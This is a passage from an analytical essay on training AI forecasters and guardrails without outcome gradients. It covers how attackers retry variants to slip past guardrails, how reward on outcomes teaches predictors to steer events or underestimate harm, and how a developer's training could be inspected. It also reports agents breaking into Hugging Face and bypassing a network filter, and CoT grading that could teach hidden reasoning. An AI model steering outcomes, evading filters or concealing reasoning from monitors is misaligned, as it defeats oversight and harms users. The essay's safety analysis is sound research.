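Scientific questions put less pressure on developers. Gwern gives the example of a system that predicts which chemical structures will make useful drugs, while doctors run the trials. The forecast doesn't change whether a compound works, and a trial can take years, so scores on released answers would provide new information slowly. New papers and experimental results can reach the predictor through its documents or its next training run. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules also require human oversight of much biomedical research, so there is less to gain by removing people from the process.

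Forecasts can still affect which compounds people test. Suppose a compound has a 40% chance of working but the predictor gives it 5%, so nobody runs a trial and the forecast is never scored. An honest forecast of 40% might lead to a trial, and its expected Brier score would then be 0.24, where 0 is perfect. If the developer gives untested compounds no penalty, training rewards the predictor for discouraging trials of uncertain drugs. Slow feedback makes this kind of training less attractive, but it doesn't make it safe.

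A guardrail, which estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, can need updating even more urgently than a market forecaster. New agents use new tools, and attackers adapt to what the guardrail misses. If attackers try 1,000 variants of an attack and each has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the guardrail, there is about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. They can then reuse the successful variant until the developer updates the guardrail.

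An old guardrail may also block too much. When the data leave the cause of a possible harm uncertain, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to express that uncertainty and the guardrail to take it into account. A well-designed guardrail would therefore become more cautious as the systems it checked grew less familiar. Customers would complain to the developer when it blocked harmless actions.

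Yet the outcomes of a guardrail's own decisions make a poor training signal. Suppose the software blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm of at least 20%, and an agent proposes something that would cause harm 90% of the time. The guardrail estimates 0.9, the software blocks the action, and no harm follows. The correct estimate then gets a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. An estimate of 0.2 would also have blocked the action and scored 0.04. Training on these scores pushes high estimates down towards the threshold, where a small error lets the action through.

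Ordinary supervised training has the same problem if it treats every blocked action as harmless. The developer needs to know what would have happened if the action had gone ahead. One way to find out is to recreate it in a closed test environment and record the result. Developers can also invent new attacks there instead of waiting for criminals to use them. Labels from these tests are better as well as safer, so guardrail developers have a practical reason to avoid training on released decisions, even though they need frequent updates.

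### Checking how a developer trained its predictor

Customers would have trouble telling whether a vendor had avoided outcome gradients. Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariant training is difficult to test or certify from a system's answers alone. To expose a violation of the formal version, a tester would have to find two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable and show that the system treats them differently.

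Calibration can reveal some steering. If a vendor publishes a closure probability of 1 for many banks and only 80% of them close, its customers can see a problem, though they might blame ordinary overconfidence. But in the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a predictor that always published 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated. It might have reached 0.9 through ordinary retraining, or because the developer rewarded its better Brier score, which is 0.09 compared with 0.24 for the equally self-consistent forecast of 0.6. Nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which had happened.

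An inspector would therefore need access to the training process. Bengio and colleagues don't describe an inspection procedure, but their rules for training and for the publishing software suggest what an inspector could check.

| What to inspect | Evidence of a violation | What an inspector could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, with dates and a copy fixed before the run | Outcomes of released answers added during the run | Improper use of outcomes that were already in the data |
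| Objective and update code | A reward based on how a released answer scored | Differences between this code and the code the developer ran |
| Saved versions and the reasons for choosing one | A choice based on errors after release | Managers' informal preference for a version that customers liked |
| Rules for publishing forecasts | Settings adjusted to improve live scores | Adjustments in response to sales or complaints |

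The inspector has to see which calculation the update code performs. The data alone isn't enough, because a developer can use the same log of warnings and closures as outcome labels or to compute outcome gradients.

An inspector could check that the developer ran that code by rerunning a few randomly chosen updates from the saved parameters and data and comparing the results. The developer would have to keep many intermediate copies of the predictor. The inspector would also need to allow for small differences, because large training runs don't always reproduce exactly. This would catch a hidden reward more reliably than questioning the finished system.

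Many forecasting vendors couldn't provide all this evidence themselves because they build on language models from larger companies. Inspecting a vendor might reveal nothing about how its supplier used customer feedback. Inspection also takes time. Drexler argues that outsiders can monitor basic AI research without slowing it down, but he excludes products that act on the world, and a forecasting service is one.

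Even a thorough inspection would show only that the developer followed the rule, not that dangerous predictors are as rare as Bengio and colleagues expect.

### How companies have treated their own limits

Before reasoning models became common, some people hoped that AI companies would avoid using reinforcement learning to make their systems more capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI described its o1 model, expresses the hope that companies will keep to pure language modelling, except for methods that promote helpfulness or alignment without greatly increasing capabilities. According to the system card for its later o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason.

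That was an outsider's hope, and OpenAI broke no promise by acting against it. The training also didn't necessarily involve answers that customers had read. The case is still relevant to premise 5, because a leading company used a training signal to improve its products despite concern about the signal's safety.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A forecasting company could likewise stop avoiding outcome gradients once a rival's scores began to improve.

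Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did give up some training time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

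In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company then paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and tool use.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that people could recognize as failures, and all of the pauses were temporary. Avoiding outcome gradients would mean giving up a method permanently, often without any incident to justify doing so. If a predictor learned to influence events, the first sign might be a better Brier score, which the company would be more likely to advertise than to investigate.

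The closest parallel is OpenAI's stated practice of withholding a system's chain of thought from the language models that grade its work during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the reasoning a system writes before answering, and researchers read it to detect misbehaviour. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, a system might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Like consequence-invariance, the practice gives up a possible training signal to avoid teaching the wrong behaviour.

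OpenAI disclosed that it had failed to keep graders from seeing chains of thought in some of the training for its recent models. It also presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed the disclosure in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

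A forecasting company could make a similar mistake. Its logs might store each released answer with its eventual score, and an engineer assembling training data could use those scores as rewards without realizing that this would reward answers for influencing the outcome. Premise 5 could then come true without anyone deciding to abandon the safer method. The review shows that outsiders can help assess such a lapse, but it depended on the company finding and disclosing the error.

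The parallel is less informative about deliberate violations. Training for influence could directly improve the scores that a forecasting vendor advertises, but it is unclear whether showing graders the reasoning would have made OpenAI's models more attractive to customers.

### Laws that reach the training signal

Regulation could make restraint less of a disadvantage by requiring it of every competitor. Gwern lists regulation and fear of disasters among the things that might slow or stop the adoption of agents. For released forecasts, a useful law would have to govern how developers use outcomes in training, and few rules are that specific.

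The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes close to requiring safer ways of updating. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

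A lender's system for scoring individual borrowers would generally count as high-risk under the Act, but a service that sold bank-failure forecasts to hedge funds probably wouldn't. The Act's wording also fits outcome gradients poorly, because it depends on whether a system continues to learn in use. A developer that took its predictor out of service once a year and retrained it on the scores of its published bank warnings might argue that the predictor doesn't learn in use.
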